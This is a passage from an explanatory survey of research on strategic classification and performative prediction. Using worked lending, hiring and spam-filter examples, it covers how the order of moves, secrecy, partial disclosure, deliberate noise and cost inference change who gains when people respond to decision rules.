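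The flat wage is only part of the explanation. In further simulations, competition between employers ties pay to the productivity estimated from test scores, but workers still tend to be worse off on average when employers anticipate their response. In some of these simulations, workers don't become more skilled either.

The effects on inequality are also uncertain. Coate and Loury designed their model to explain how two groups with the same abilities and training costs can end up with different skills. An employer who expects few skilled workers in one group may set that group's cut-off so high that few of its members train, which confirms the expectation. Somerstep and colleagues prove that an anticipating employer with a very accurate test avoids most or all of this gap, because it profits from getting both groups to train. But anticipating employers discriminate no less than reactive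 ones in the simulations where training costs differ between groups and hiring from one group affects the value of hiring from the other.

### Who gains under each condition

| Condition | Who gains | Measure of the gain | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| People want correct predictions and have good enough guesses of their own | The modeller, and also users if changing their features is cheap enough | Accuracy, which leaves out users' effort | The best model if nobody reacts |
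| The best rule uses causal features, and a wrongful acceptance costs people more than the threshold for δ2 | The lender, and applicants on average, though some lose loans they would have repaid | Fewer mistakes for the lender; for applicants, the value of acceptance minus effort and the harm from default | A lender who ignores reactions |
| The score equals true qualification and people understand it fully | The modeller gets accurate scores, and nobody becomes less qualified | True qualifications | The same people before they react |
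| The score equals true qualification but people know only how it behaves near their own position | The modeller gets accurate scores, but people may become more or less qualified | True qualifications | The same people before they react |
| An employer anticipates that workers will train, and they can't game its test | The employer; workers usually become more skilled but are worse off on average in simulations | Profit for the employer; for workers, skill, or wages minus training costs | An employer who only reacts |

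## How the order of moves and what people are told change who gains

In most models of strategic classification, the modeller announces a rule and keeps it in place while people respond. The results can change if people effectively move first, or if they know only part of the rule.

### When people move first

A modeller who retrains much faster than people adapt gives them the first move. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a spam filter that retrains every few hours, while spammers change their emails once a week. The filter will soon be retrained on any email that gets past it, so the spammers do better to choose emails that will still get through after retraining. If the filter stayed the same for months, they would respond to the current filter instead.

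Zrnic and colleagues also mention ride-sharing drivers who sometimes logged off together. The company's pricing algorithm raised fares in response to the apparent shortage, and the drivers then logged back on.

The paper proves that, under certain conditions, each side gets the outcome of a leader-follower game in which the slower side leads. A modeller can therefore choose who leads by choosing how often to retrain. Applicants here consider how their behaviour affects the next rule, whereas in the earlier retraining examples they reacted only to the current one.

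The paper's regression example shows how both sides can gain. Suppose a lender predicts applicants' future income from one feature, which has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The true weight on the feature, β, is 1, so an applicant's income is her original feature plus random noise. Everybody can raise the feature by up to B = 2 at no cost, but this doesn't change their income. If everyone raises it by s and the lender gives it a weight of θ, the lender's loss above the unavoidable noise is

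½(1 − θ)² + ½s²θ².

The first part is the loss from using the wrong weight, and the second is the loss from overestimating everyone by sθ. For a given s, the best weight is θ = 1/(1 + s²).

| Everyone's shift | Lender's best weight | Average rise in predictions | Lender's loss above noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.40 |

When the lender leads, people shift by 2 whatever positive weight it chooses, so it chooses 0.2. When people lead, they shift by only 1, because a larger shift would make the lender discount the feature so much that the predictions about them would fall. The lender's loss is 0.25 when people lead, down from 0.40, and people's average gain is 0.5, up from 0.4, although nobody's income has changed. The figures are the same with several uncorrelated features of unit variance, as long as the vector of true weights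 has length 1.

A lender who moves first can't get this result by promising a weight of 0.5. People would respond by shifting by 2, and the lender's loss would be 0.625.

Some applicants lose when people lead, despite the average gain. An applicant whose feature starts at x gets a prediction of 0.5(x + 1) when people lead and 0.2(x + 2) when the lender leads. The first is higher only if x is above −1/3. If the feature follows a bell curve, about 37% of applicants get a lower prediction when people lead.

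### Why the gain is fragile

If people can shift by no more than 1, the order of moves makes no difference, because they shift by the full 1 either way. Even with a higher limit, the gain depends on people acting together. When the weight is 0.5 and everyone else shifts by 1, an applicant who shifts by 2 raises her own prediction by 1 instead of 0.5, and her choice hardly affects the next rule. If everyone reasons this way, the weight falls back to 0.2. The drivers avoided this problem by coordinating.

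The regression example also relies on the lender's rule having no constant term, though most real regressions have one. With a constant term, the lender could subtract the average shift from everyone's prediction. Whichever side moved first, the lender would then have no loss beyond that due to noise, and people would gain nothing on average.

Zrnic and colleagues find a similar result for logistic regression, a common method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, when only unqualified people change their features. The lender can't simply undo their shift by adjusting a constant, because that would also lower the scores of qualified people. The paper proves that neither side is ever worse off in this setting when people lead than when they follow. People do at least as well because they can always make the shift they would have made as followers, and the lender will respond with the same rule.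 The lender does at least as well because people who follow always choose the shift that hurts it most.

Evidence for a strict gain in the logistic case comes only from simulations. With a shift of up to 2, both sides gained when 10% or 50% of people were qualified, but not when 90% were.

The theory assumes that people are "no-regret" learners, whose average results over time approach those of the best fixed choice they could have made. This is more plausible for drivers who work every day than for people who apply for a mortgage twice in their lives. Zrnic and colleagues also have no general condition for when both sides prefer people to lead. If both sides wanted to lead, each might keep slowing its updates to get the first move, and they might never interact.

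### When secrecy hurts both sides

Keeping the rule secret may not stop gaming, because people can still guess it from the decisions that friends or strangers received. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) studies a firm that designs its rule for people who know it exactly, then hides it. The paper defines the price of opacity as the firm's error rate when people respond to their guess, minus its error rate when they know the rule.

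A small mistake in the guess can have a large effect. Suppose scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and applicants will repay only if they start at 0.5 or above. As in the loan example, a loan is worth 1 and raising a score by d costs 4d. A public cut-off of 0.75 classifies every applicant correctly, because only those who will repay find it worth reaching.

If the lender hides the cut-off and applicants guess 0.74, everyone who climbs stops just short of the real cut-off. The lender then rejects everyone who starts between 0.5 and 0.75. These are half of the applicants who would have repaid, and the lender's error rate rises from 0% to 25%. An applicant at 0.6 spends 0.56 and gets nothing, though spending 0.6 would have got her a loan worth 1. A guess of 0.76 does much less damage, since only applicants between 0.5 and 0.51 give up.

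Ghalme and colleagues prove that hiding a given rule can turn acceptances into rejections but never the reverse. Applicants can't do better by guessing a rule than by knowing it, so if the firm's errors also rise, both sides lose. The firm's errors are certain to rise when the share of people who lose an acceptance is more than twice its error rate under the public rule. The number of lost acceptances that were mistakes can't exceed the public rule's total errors, so more than half of the lost acceptances must have been correct, and hiding the rule adds more errors than it removes.

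Secrecy can also help the firm. If the lender in the example used a cut-off of 0.5, publishing it would let in everyone above 0.25, for an error rate of 25%. If the lender kept it secret and applicants guessed 0.49, those who climbed to 0.49 would all fail and the lender would make no mistakes. The lender would gain at the expense of applicants who spent money on a failed attempt.

Ghalme and colleagues tested a rule designed to resist gaming on 20,222 loan requests from Prosper, a peer-to-peer lending site. When the rule was secret, simulated applicants inferred it from a sample of earlier decisions. Compared with publishing the rule, secrecy raised the error rate by about 9 percentage points when applicants saw few decisions and by about 4 points when they saw 4,096. When they saw very few, the lender rejected about half of the qualified applicants it would have accepted under a public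 rule. People with few contacts to learn from would therefore be at a disadvantage. The test used the site's own risk scores in place of actual repayment, so it doesn't measure how many good borrowers a real lender would lose.

Poor information can hurt the advantaged group more than the disadvantaged one. *The Disparate Effects of Partial Information in Bayesian Strategic Learning* (Avasarala, Wang and Ziani, 2025) studies two groups that see a noisy version of a scoring rule. Suppose the true rule adds 1 to a person's score for each unit of a feature, and changing the feature by d costs d²/2 in group A and d² in group B, the disadvantaged group. Everyone takes what they see at face value, and their errors have a standard deviation of σ. The average net gain is then (1 − σ²)/2 in group A and (1 − σ²)/4 in group B, so the errors reduce it by σ²/2 in group A but only σ²/4 in group B.

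With no noise, group A gains 0.5 and group B gains 0.25. When the noise level σ is 2, group A loses 1.5 and group B loses 0.75, because people in group A find changes easier and so make bigger mistakes. The gap grows without limit as the noise increases further.

The gap between the groups' average score gains stays bounded if people allow for the noise in what they see and combine it with their earlier beliefs. Avasarala and colleagues find that the gap is often smallest when the modeller reveals an intermediate amount. But a small gap doesn't mean that people benefit. If both groups start out believing that the feature lowers their scores as much as it really raises them, and they trust the signal as much as that belief, they will conclude on average that the feature doesn't matter. The gap then disappears because neither group gains anything.

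### Telling people part of the rule

A modeller can also reveal something true about the rule without revealing all of it. A lender, for example, might say that it ignores collateral. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, 2024) studies a modeller who has already fixed a rule and chooses what to reveal about it to make the rule as accurate as possible. People start with shared beliefs about which rules are likely, then discard those that the announcement excludes.

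Suppose applicants' starting scores are spread evenly from 0 to 2.5, and those who start at 1 or above are qualified. Acceptance adds 1 to an applicant's utility, and raising a score by d subtracts d. The cut-off is 1.8, but applicants think it is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.5 to 2.5.

| What the lender reveals | Who gets in | Lender's error rate | Applicants' average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
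| Nothing | Those who start at 1.8 or above | 32% | 0.28 |
| The cut-off is between 1.6 and 2 | Those who start above 1 | 0% | 0.40 |
| The cut-off is 1.8 | Those who start above 0.8 | 8% | 0.48 |

If the lender says nothing, no applicants raise their scores, because an increase of 0.1 costs 0.1 but seems to improve the chance of acceptance by only 5 percentage points. If the lender announces the range, applicants who raise their scores go all the way to 2 to be safe, which is worthwhile only for those who start above 1.

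Compared with secrecy, the announcement helps the lender and the average applicant. When scores are evenly spread and the announced range ends 1 above the qualifying score, both gain if the hidden cut-off is more than 0.5 above that score. Applicants who start between 1.8 and 2 still lose, because they would have got the loan anyway and now raise their scores unnecessarily. Compared with a public cut-off, the announcement makes the lender more accurate but leaves applicants worse off on average.

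A lender who could change its rule would not need the range, because publishing a cut-off of 2 would give the same result. Partial disclosure is more useful to the modeller when the rule is fixed or when scores can't go high enough for a public cut-off to keep unqualified people out.

In one such case from Cohen and colleagues, scores are spread evenly from 0 to 2 and people are qualified only from 1.9. The best public cut-off is 2, which classifies 55% of people correctly because everyone above 1 can reach it. Suppose the cut-off is still 2, but people think there is a 90% chance that it is 1.8 and a 10% chance that it is 2. If the lender truthfully confirms only that it is one of the two, it makes no mistakes, because everyone who starts between 0.9 and 1.8 gives up utility to reach 1.8 and is then rejected. Applicants' average utility is −0.155, compared with 0.25 when the lender tells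 them the cut-off.

The preferred amount of disclosure also depends on which mistakes the modeller wants to avoid. Cohen and colleagues prove that full disclosure minimises wrongful rejections when the cut-off is at or above the true standard. Disclosing nothing is at least as good as full disclosure for avoiding wrongful acceptances. A lender who mainly fears defaults therefore has a reason to disclose nothing, even if this shuts out people who would repay.

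### Advice that people have reason to follow

A lender can instead keep its rule secret and advise each applicant on what to do. Harris, Talwalkar and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian Persuasion for Algorithmic Recourse*, ask when an applicant should follow such advice, given that the lender has its own interests. Before training its model, the lender commits to an advice policy and tells applicants what it is.

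In the paper's main example, an applicant can pay off some debt or do nothing. The lender wants her to pay off the debt whether or not she then gets a loan. Let m be the probability that paying makes the difference between rejection and acceptance. Otherwise she would be rejected even if she paid, or accepted even if she didn't. The lender always advises her to pay when it would make the difference, and does so with probability q when it wouldn't. If a loan is worth 1 and paying costs c, she has reason to follow the advice as long as

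q ≤ m(1 − c) / [c(1 − m)].

For instance, if m = 0.2 and c = 0.5, q can be at most 0.25.

| What the lender reveals | Chance that she pays off the debt | Her average gain compared with secrecy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0 |
| Advice with q = 0.1 | 28% | 0.06 |
| Advice with q = 0.25 | 40% | 0 |
| The whole rule | 20% | 0.10 |

When secrecy would lead her to do nothing, both sides gain from advice if c is below 1 and q is below its limit. At the limit, she gains nothing on average, because her payment doesn't affect the decision half of the times she follows the advice. A lender who cares only about getting debts paid will choose the limit and keep the whole benefit. Harris and colleagues say that optimal advice never leaves applicants worse off on average. This is true compared with secrecy, but in the example she would do better if she knew the rule.

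The lender's advantage can be very large when the recommended action costs the applicant little. If paying down debt costs her 0.01 and changes the loan decision 0.99% of the time, the lender can get her to pay 99% of the time. She would pay less than 1% of the time if she knew the rule, and never if she got no information. These figures leave out any benefit she gets from having less debt. If that benefit is large, following the lender's advice could be good for her even when paying doesn't affect the loan decision.

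Harris and colleagues also simulated advice for 9,282 people who had received home-equity credit lines. The lender did better with advice than with secrecy or full disclosure, especially when people were less certain about the rule. The simulation used invented costs and effects for the actions, and the reported results cover only the lender's outcomes. The model also assumes that advice stays private, since applicants who shared their advice with each other might work out the rule.

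### Rules that are noisy on purpose

If a rule includes a lottery, applicants can know the rule completely and still be unsure of the decision. In the loan example, a lottery made the lender more accurate without changing any applicant's expected utility. Braverman and Garg give a simpler case that a modeller can adapt so that both sides gain.

In one example, half of the applicants are qualified and have a high score, and the rest are unqualified and have a low one. Acceptance is worth 1, and unqualified applicants can fake a high score for 0.5. Any yes-or-no rule is right only half the time, because it ends up accepting everybody or rejecting everybody. If the modeller instead always accepts high scores and accepts low scores with a probability of 0.5, nobody gains by faking and accuracy rises to 75%. Unqualified applicants get 0.5 on average, the same as they would net by faking a high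 score.

If the modeller raises the probability to 0.6, accuracy is 70% and unqualified applicants get 0.6. Both the modeller and the unqualified applicants are then better off than when everyone gets in by showing a high score, and qualified applicants lose nothing. Any probability between 0.5 and 1 has this effect, and the higher it is, the more of the gain goes to unqualified applicants.

Braverman and Garg prove that, for a broad class of cost functions, a rule under which nobody changes their features can always achieve the highest possible value of accuracy minus the effort of qualified people. But once nobody games the rule, the modeller has a reason to break its promise to use it, as with the lottery in the loan example.

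Noisier features avoid this problem, because the modeller never sees the exact scores. If a test result depends partly on luck, a little cramming raises the chance of passing only slightly, so there is less reason to cram. Braverman and Garg show that this can make a yes-or-no rule more accurate than it would be with exact scores. In one of their examples, two groups are equally qualified, but one finds gaming harder than the other. With exact scores, the most accurate single rule makes more mistakes about the smaller group, whether that group finds gaming easier or harder. The right amount of noise makes the rule equally accurate for both groups, and for some costs it also raises overall accuracy. A regulator could make the features noisier by limiting the information the modeller may collect.

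## How to foresee and weigh the effects before deployment

In most of the examples so far, the modeller knew how people would respond to any rule, but a real modeller usually has records from only a few past models. Izzo and colleagues say that the distribution an optimal model induces deserves study in its own right. Studying it before deployment requires an estimate of the distribution map. Someone then has to decide how much the effects on people should count.

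### Learning from past predictions

Ordinary records sometimes show what a prediction did to the person it was about. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, work out when. They consider predictions that change outcomes but not features, as when a risk score determines a borrower's interest rate. The quantity they want is the expected outcome for someone with features x if the modeller sets the prediction about her to ŷ:

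M(x, ŷ) = E[Y | X = x, do(Ŷ = ŷ)].

Anyone who knows this function can put in a new model's predictions and calculate the outcomes without deploying it.

Suppose a borrower's debt x lies between 0 and 1, and her chance of default is 0.4x + 0.5ŷ, where ŷ is the lender's predicted risk. The prediction affects default because a higher predicted risk means a higher interest rate. The lender's current model predicts ŷ = 0.8x, which is exactly right once the higher rate has had its effect. At least three explanations fit the lender's records perfectly. The table shows what each implies for borrowers with a debt of 0.5.

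| Explanation | Default rate if the lender predicts 40%, as now | Default rate if it predicts 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Debt and the prediction both matter (the truth) | 40% | 30% |
| Only debt matters | 40% | 40% |
| Only the prediction matters | 40% | 20% |

More records of the same kind won't help, because everyone with the same debt gets the same prediction. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, this problem arises whenever features fully determine predictions. They describe three ways to overcome it.

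The simplest way to measure the effect of predictions is for the lender to add random noise to them. Borrowers with the same debt then get different predictions, and comparing these borrowers reveals the effect. In simulations with 200,000 records, a little noise was enough. But the comparison covers only predictions that the old model had some chance of making. The lender would also in effect be setting interest rates at random, which Mendler-Dünner and colleagues say regulation currently rules out.

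A second way works if the deployed model is more complicated than the relationship between features and outcomes. Suppose debt, x, has a straight-line effect on default, but the model predicts ŷ = 0.8x². Any curve in the default rates must then come from the predictions. But if the effect of debt is actually curved, the lender will mistake that curve for an effect of its predictions.

The third way works when predictions are given as labels, such as high or low risk. The modeller can measure a label's effect by checking whether outcomes jump at the cut-off where the label changes, as in the study of Wisconsin's schools. To apply the result to people far from the cut-off, the modeller has to assume that the label affects them as much as it affects people near it.

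The researchers tested this on census data with simulated effects. When features fully determined the old predictions, a model that used those predictions as an input attributed the outcomes entirely to them, as in the third explanation in the table. It did worse than a model that didn't use them. When any of the three conditions held, the model with the old predictions as an input predicted outcomes under a new model as well as if it had been trained on data from the new model's deployment. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues still recommend changing a deployed model in small steps, because errors grow as the new predictions move away from the old ones.

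All of this requires the modeller to record its predictions, which public datasets rarely include. A self-interested modeller has good reason to keep these records, because they help it avoid mistakes and steer the population. An auditor with the same records could estimate whether people's outcomes improved. The method doesn't cover gaming, which changes features, or cases where a prediction about one person affects others.

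### Inferring people's costs

To predict gaming, a modeller needs to know how hard people find it to change their features. A wrong guess can be worse than not using the features at all. In an example that Bracale, Somerstep and colleagues (2024), in *Microfoundation Inference for Strategic Prediction*, use to show this, a lender predicts income by giving a feature a weight of θ. With one feature, which has a variance of 1 and a true weight of 1, a person who raises it by d pays md²/2, so everyone raises it by θ/m. Their incomes don't change. The lender's squared error, beyond unavoidable noise, is

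(1 − θ)² + θ⁴/m².

If the lender assumes that m = 1, it chooses a weight of about 0.59 and expects an error of 0.29. If changing the feature is really ten times easier, so that m = 0.1, the error is about 12. Predicting the average income for everyone would give an error of only 1, and the best weight, about 0.16, gives 0.77. (As in the earlier regression example, a rule with a constant term would do much better here, but not if people's costs varied widely.)

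Björkegren and colleagues measured costs by paying people to change single behaviours. Bracale and colleagues infer them from data collected before and after a deployment. If the lender used a weight of 0.2 and the feature rose by 2 on average, then 0.2/m = 2, so the cost parameter m is 0.1.

With several features and less regular costs, the calculation needs more structure. A few deployments show only the changes that people made under those models, and many cost functions could explain them. Bracale and colleagues therefore restrict the cost of moving from z to z′ to the form

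c(z, z′) = φ(z′) − φ(z) − ∇φ(z)·(z′ − z),

where φ is an unknown convex function and ∇φ is its slope. Squared distance is a special case. Under a best response, the slope of φ at a person's new position, minus the slope of the benefit there, equals the slope of φ at her old position. The method searches for the φ that makes these two quantities match across the whole population, so it doesn't need to follow individuals over time.

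The restriction excludes some familiar cases, such as the loan example. Costs of this form make the first small change almost free, but in the loan example each step costs the same. The matching condition also requires a benefit that rises smoothly, and a yes-or-no loan decision does not provide one.

The modeller must also supply a value for the benefit people receive. Bracale and colleagues report that if this value is wrong, their method still predicts people's responses correctly but gets their costs wrong. If a loan is worth twice what the lender thinks, the lender could forecast applicants' behaviour perfectly while underestimating their costs by half, so accurate forecasts are not enough to show that the burden has been measured correctly.

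*Learning the Distribution Map in Reverse Causal Performative Prediction* (Bracale, Maity and colleagues, 2025) lets costs differ between people who choose among a few actions. In the labour market where workers can pay for training, suppose training raises a worker's expected pay by 0.3 under one cut-off, and 20% of workers train. Under another cut-off it raises expected pay by 0.6 and 50% train, so 30% of workers have training costs between 0.3 and 0.6. Each cut-off reveals one more point in the distribution of costs, but the employer has to try it on real workers first.

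### Changing people makes it harder to learn about them

Trying a model on people can also weaken the guarantee of how well it will do on the wider population. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) proves upper limits on how much worse a model can do on that population than on the sample of people it was trained on. These limits rise with the share of the sample that has changed in response to predictions.

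In the worst case, a test before deployment misleads because the people sampled respond to the model differently from the rest of the population. Suppose a navigation app tests its forecasts on drivers in San Francisco, who behave as predicted. If drivers in the rest of the Bay Area avoid the roads where the app predicts congestion, its forecasts will be wrong there despite the successful test.

Rodemann and colleagues illustrate the limits with German employment records for 60,147 people who lost their jobs in 2012. Within 14 days, at least one recorded feature had changed for 1,816 of them, or 3%. The theorem guarantees, with 95% confidence, that a retrained model's loss on the population exceeds its loss on the sample by no more than about 0.3. Sampling error accounts for only 0.01 of this, and the 3% who changed for the rest. The guarantee is loose, since a model that gave everyone a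 50% chance of staying unemployed would have a loss of 0.69.

A second test simulates a job centre that trains the people with the highest predicted risk of long-term unemployment, and assumes that everyone it trains finds work. The guarantee weakens as the share in training rises from 1% to 50%. Rodemann and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between changing the world and learning from it.

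The evidence for the trade-off is mathematical. The real records contain no predictions, so the 3% may have changed for other reasons, and a weaker guarantee doesn't prove that actual errors increase. Even if they do, a job centre shouldn't necessarily train fewer people. Its purpose is to get people into work, which may justify less reliable predictions.

Changed samples are still useful for estimating how many people will react. If 3% of 1,000 people react to one deployment, the paper's formula puts the share in the population below 3.9% with 95% confidence. If 3% react in each of four rounds, the limit falls to 3.4%, provided we can treat the rounds as independent. Rodemann and colleagues advise using the original model for new people, because it has the strongest guarantee, and using the later data to estimate how far the population will shift.

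### Putting a price on burden

Once the modeller can predict the effects, it still has to decide how much they matter. Milli and colleagues recommend weighing accuracy against burden when choosing a cut-off between τ0 and τ*, the range in which guarding against gaming improves accuracy. One way to do this is to choose the cut-off that maximises accuracy minus w times the social burden. In the loan example, the best cut-off satisfies

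1.5 − 2τ = 4wτ².

| Weight on burden, w | Best cut-off | Accuracy | Social burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 (τ*) | 75% | 0.563 |
| 0.1 | 0.66 | 74.2% | 0.387 |
| 0.25 | 0.58 | 72.1% | 0.262 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 (τ0) | 68.75% | 0.167 |

With a weight of 0.1, raising the average burden by the value of a whole loan is as bad as losing ten percentage points of accuracy. Even this small weight cuts the burden by almost a third, and it lowers the lender's accuracy by less than one percentage point. A weight above 0.5 would put the cut-off below τ0. Milli and colleagues exclude such cut-offs from their range, but these also lower both the burden and accuracy.

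How to weigh the effects depends on the case. Milli and colleagues give the example of a university that requires standardised tests, which can cost applicants hundreds of dollars. If the scores hardly improve admissions decisions, the university may do better to drop the requirement. To decide, it would need to know how much accuracy it would lose and how much money and time applicants spend on the tests.

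The people who qualify for disaster aid are those in need, and they may find it extremely hard to change their features to meet a strict rule. But a lenient rule lets others qualify by gaming it and use up scarce aid. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend a cut-off between the two extremes.

In both cases, the organisation that makes the decisions sets the weight, unless a regulator does. A modeller acting only in its own interest would set w to zero and choose τ*. It might still start at τ0 and raise the cut-off gradually, as Milli and colleagues suggest for a new rule, because guarding against gaming too early reduces its accuracy. But this spares applicants the higher cut-off only until they learn to game the rule.

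### Penalising harm and rewarding improvement

When people can change their true outcomes, the modeller can account for those changes during training. Rosenfeld, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) observe in *From Predictions to Decisions* that people will act on predictions whether or not the model was meant to guide them. Their method, look-ahead regularisation, estimates how people will respond to a model and adds a penalty to the model's training loss if their outcomes would get worse. They tested it on synthetic data and on data about wine and diabetes progression.

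In the example of the company whose truthful score misled applicants, those with an ability of 0.4 overshot to 0.8, and their suitability fell from 0.96 to 0.64. A penalty for this harm would disappear if the company halved the score's slope at their starting point to 0.4, because they would then stop at 0.6, where their suitability is again 0.96. A slope of 0.2 would be better still, because they would stop at 0.5, where suitability peaks. But a penalty for harm alone gives the company no reason to prefer a slope of 0.2 to one of 0.4.

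Xie and Zhang therefore reward improvement as well. Because the modeller, the population and society are guaranteed to do best under the same rule only in restrictive conditions, the method gives each a separate term:

loss = prediction loss + λ₁ × (improvement loss + safety loss) + λ₂ × underestimation loss.

The modeller first trains a model of h, the probability that someone with given features is qualified. At each training step, the modeller calculates how people would respond to the current rule and what their h would then be. The improvement loss is the average of −log h after the response, so it falls as people become better qualified. The safety loss counts the same quantity again for anyone whose h would fall. The underestimation loss applies to people whom the rule currently scores below their true h.

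The table compares this method with the look-ahead penalty on three datasets. The social welfare figure covers improvement and safety. Underestimation is zero if the model underrates nobody.

| Data | Method | Accuracy | Social welfare | Underestimation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | Look-ahead penalty | 71% | 0.07 | −0.22 |
| Synthetic | Separate weights | 75% | 0.30 | −0.14 |
| German credit | Look-ahead penalty | 77.9% | 0.030 | −0.099 |
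| German credit | Separate weights | 73.6% | 0.022 | −0.052 |
| Californian incomes | Look-ahead penalty | 76% | 0.12 | −0.15 |
| Californian incomes | Separate weights | 77% | 0.40 | −0.21 |

On the synthetic and income data, separate weights produced much more improvement than ordinary training with no loss of accuracy, although the income model underestimated people more. On the German data, separate weights roughly halved underestimation, but accuracy fell and people improved no more than under ordinary training. Ordinary training did slightly better there when Xie and Zhang added the three measures together. The German dataset has only 1,000 people, and accuracy varied so much between runs that the difference may be due to chance.

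Xie and Zhang chose the weights λ₁ and λ₂ by testing several values and keeping those with the highest total of the three measures. Using the total treats a point of accuracy as worth the same as a point of improvement, which is a value judgement. They note that someone who cared more about underestimation could choose different weights. They also found that higher total welfare did not make the model fairer between groups.

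The results depend on strong assumptions about people. Xie and Zhang simulated people's responses using invented values for how hard it is to change features, and counted a change as an improvement whenever their model of h predicted that it was one. A real modeller would need to know which features are causal, and would need controlled experiments to learn how people respond. Xie and Zhang acknowledge that such experiments can be expensive, and warn that the method may fail if the estimates are wrong.

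A self-interested lender might give some weight to improvement if better-qualified borrowers repaid more often. It has less reason to care about underestimating people, except where doing so loses it good customers. Such a lender can't decide these weights from the accuracy figures alone, because those figures describe people as they were before responding to the model.

### Asking people what accuracy is worth to them

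In all these methods, the modeller or a regulator sets the weights. *Welfare-Optimal Classification with Accuracy Auctions* (Sadi, Saig and Rosenfeld, 2026) lets the people concerned set them. The method is for services such as medical diagnosis or career advice, where people want the model to be right about them. Since no model is right about everyone, training determines who gets the correct predictions. Sadi and colleagues measure welfare as the average value people get from correct predictions, and assume that only the person herself knows how much she values a correct prediction.

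If the modeller asked people how much they value a correct prediction, everyone would have reason to name the highest possible value. In an accuracy auction, people in the training data submit bids, and the modeller weights each person's data by their bid when training the model. Anyone who gets a correct prediction pays the lowest bid that would still have secured it, and everyone else pays nothing.

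Suppose a model can be right either about Ann or about both Bea and Cal. A correct prediction is worth 5 to Ann, 3 to Bea and 1 to Cal. If they all bid honestly, the model is right about Ann. She pays 4, the total of the other two bids. A higher bid wouldn't change her payment, and a bid below 4 would lose her a prediction worth more than it costs. If the prediction were worth only 3.5 to her, she could still win by bidding more than 4, but she would lose 0.5 overall. Sadi and colleagues prove that raising a person's weight never turns a correct prediction about her into a wrong one, which makes honest bidding the best strategy in general.

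Only people in the training data pay. For a large class of linear models, the expected total payment has a fixed upper limit, however many people take part. A person pays only if her bid decides whether the prediction about her is correct, so she has to be close to the model's decision boundary. More data put more people near the boundary but reduce each person's influence on it, and the two effects cancel out. With a nearest-neighbour model, which classifies people by the most similar cases, total payments can grow in proportion to the number of people.

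Sadi and colleagues tested the auction on American census data, with invented values in place of real bids. At most 20 people paid. When values depended on how many hours people worked, training on them raised welfare by up to 5% with little loss of accuracy. When values depended on the outcome being predicted, welfare rose by up to 23% but accuracy fell by up to 21%, because the model favoured the group with more at stake.

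Weights that people set by bidding can still be unfair, because someone who badly needs a correct diagnosis may not be able to afford a bid that reflects its value to her. The few who bid also pay for a model that benefits everyone, so Sadi and colleagues suggest that the modeller could subsidise them.

The auction wouldn't work for the loan example because it requires each person to prefer a correct prediction to a wrong one, and applicants who will default usually don't. It also assumes that people's features and outcomes are fixed, so it can be used to weigh the benefits of accuracy but not to predict how a model will change people.

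A modeller who cares only about accuracy has no reason to hold such an auction, and the payments are too small to make it profitable. A modeller who charges for predictions might gain if customers would pay more for predictions that are right when it matters most to them. Sadi and colleagues also consider a modeller who values both accuracy and welfare, giving each person a weight of (1 − α) + αv, where v is her value. A regulator could require a higher α to give welfare more weight.
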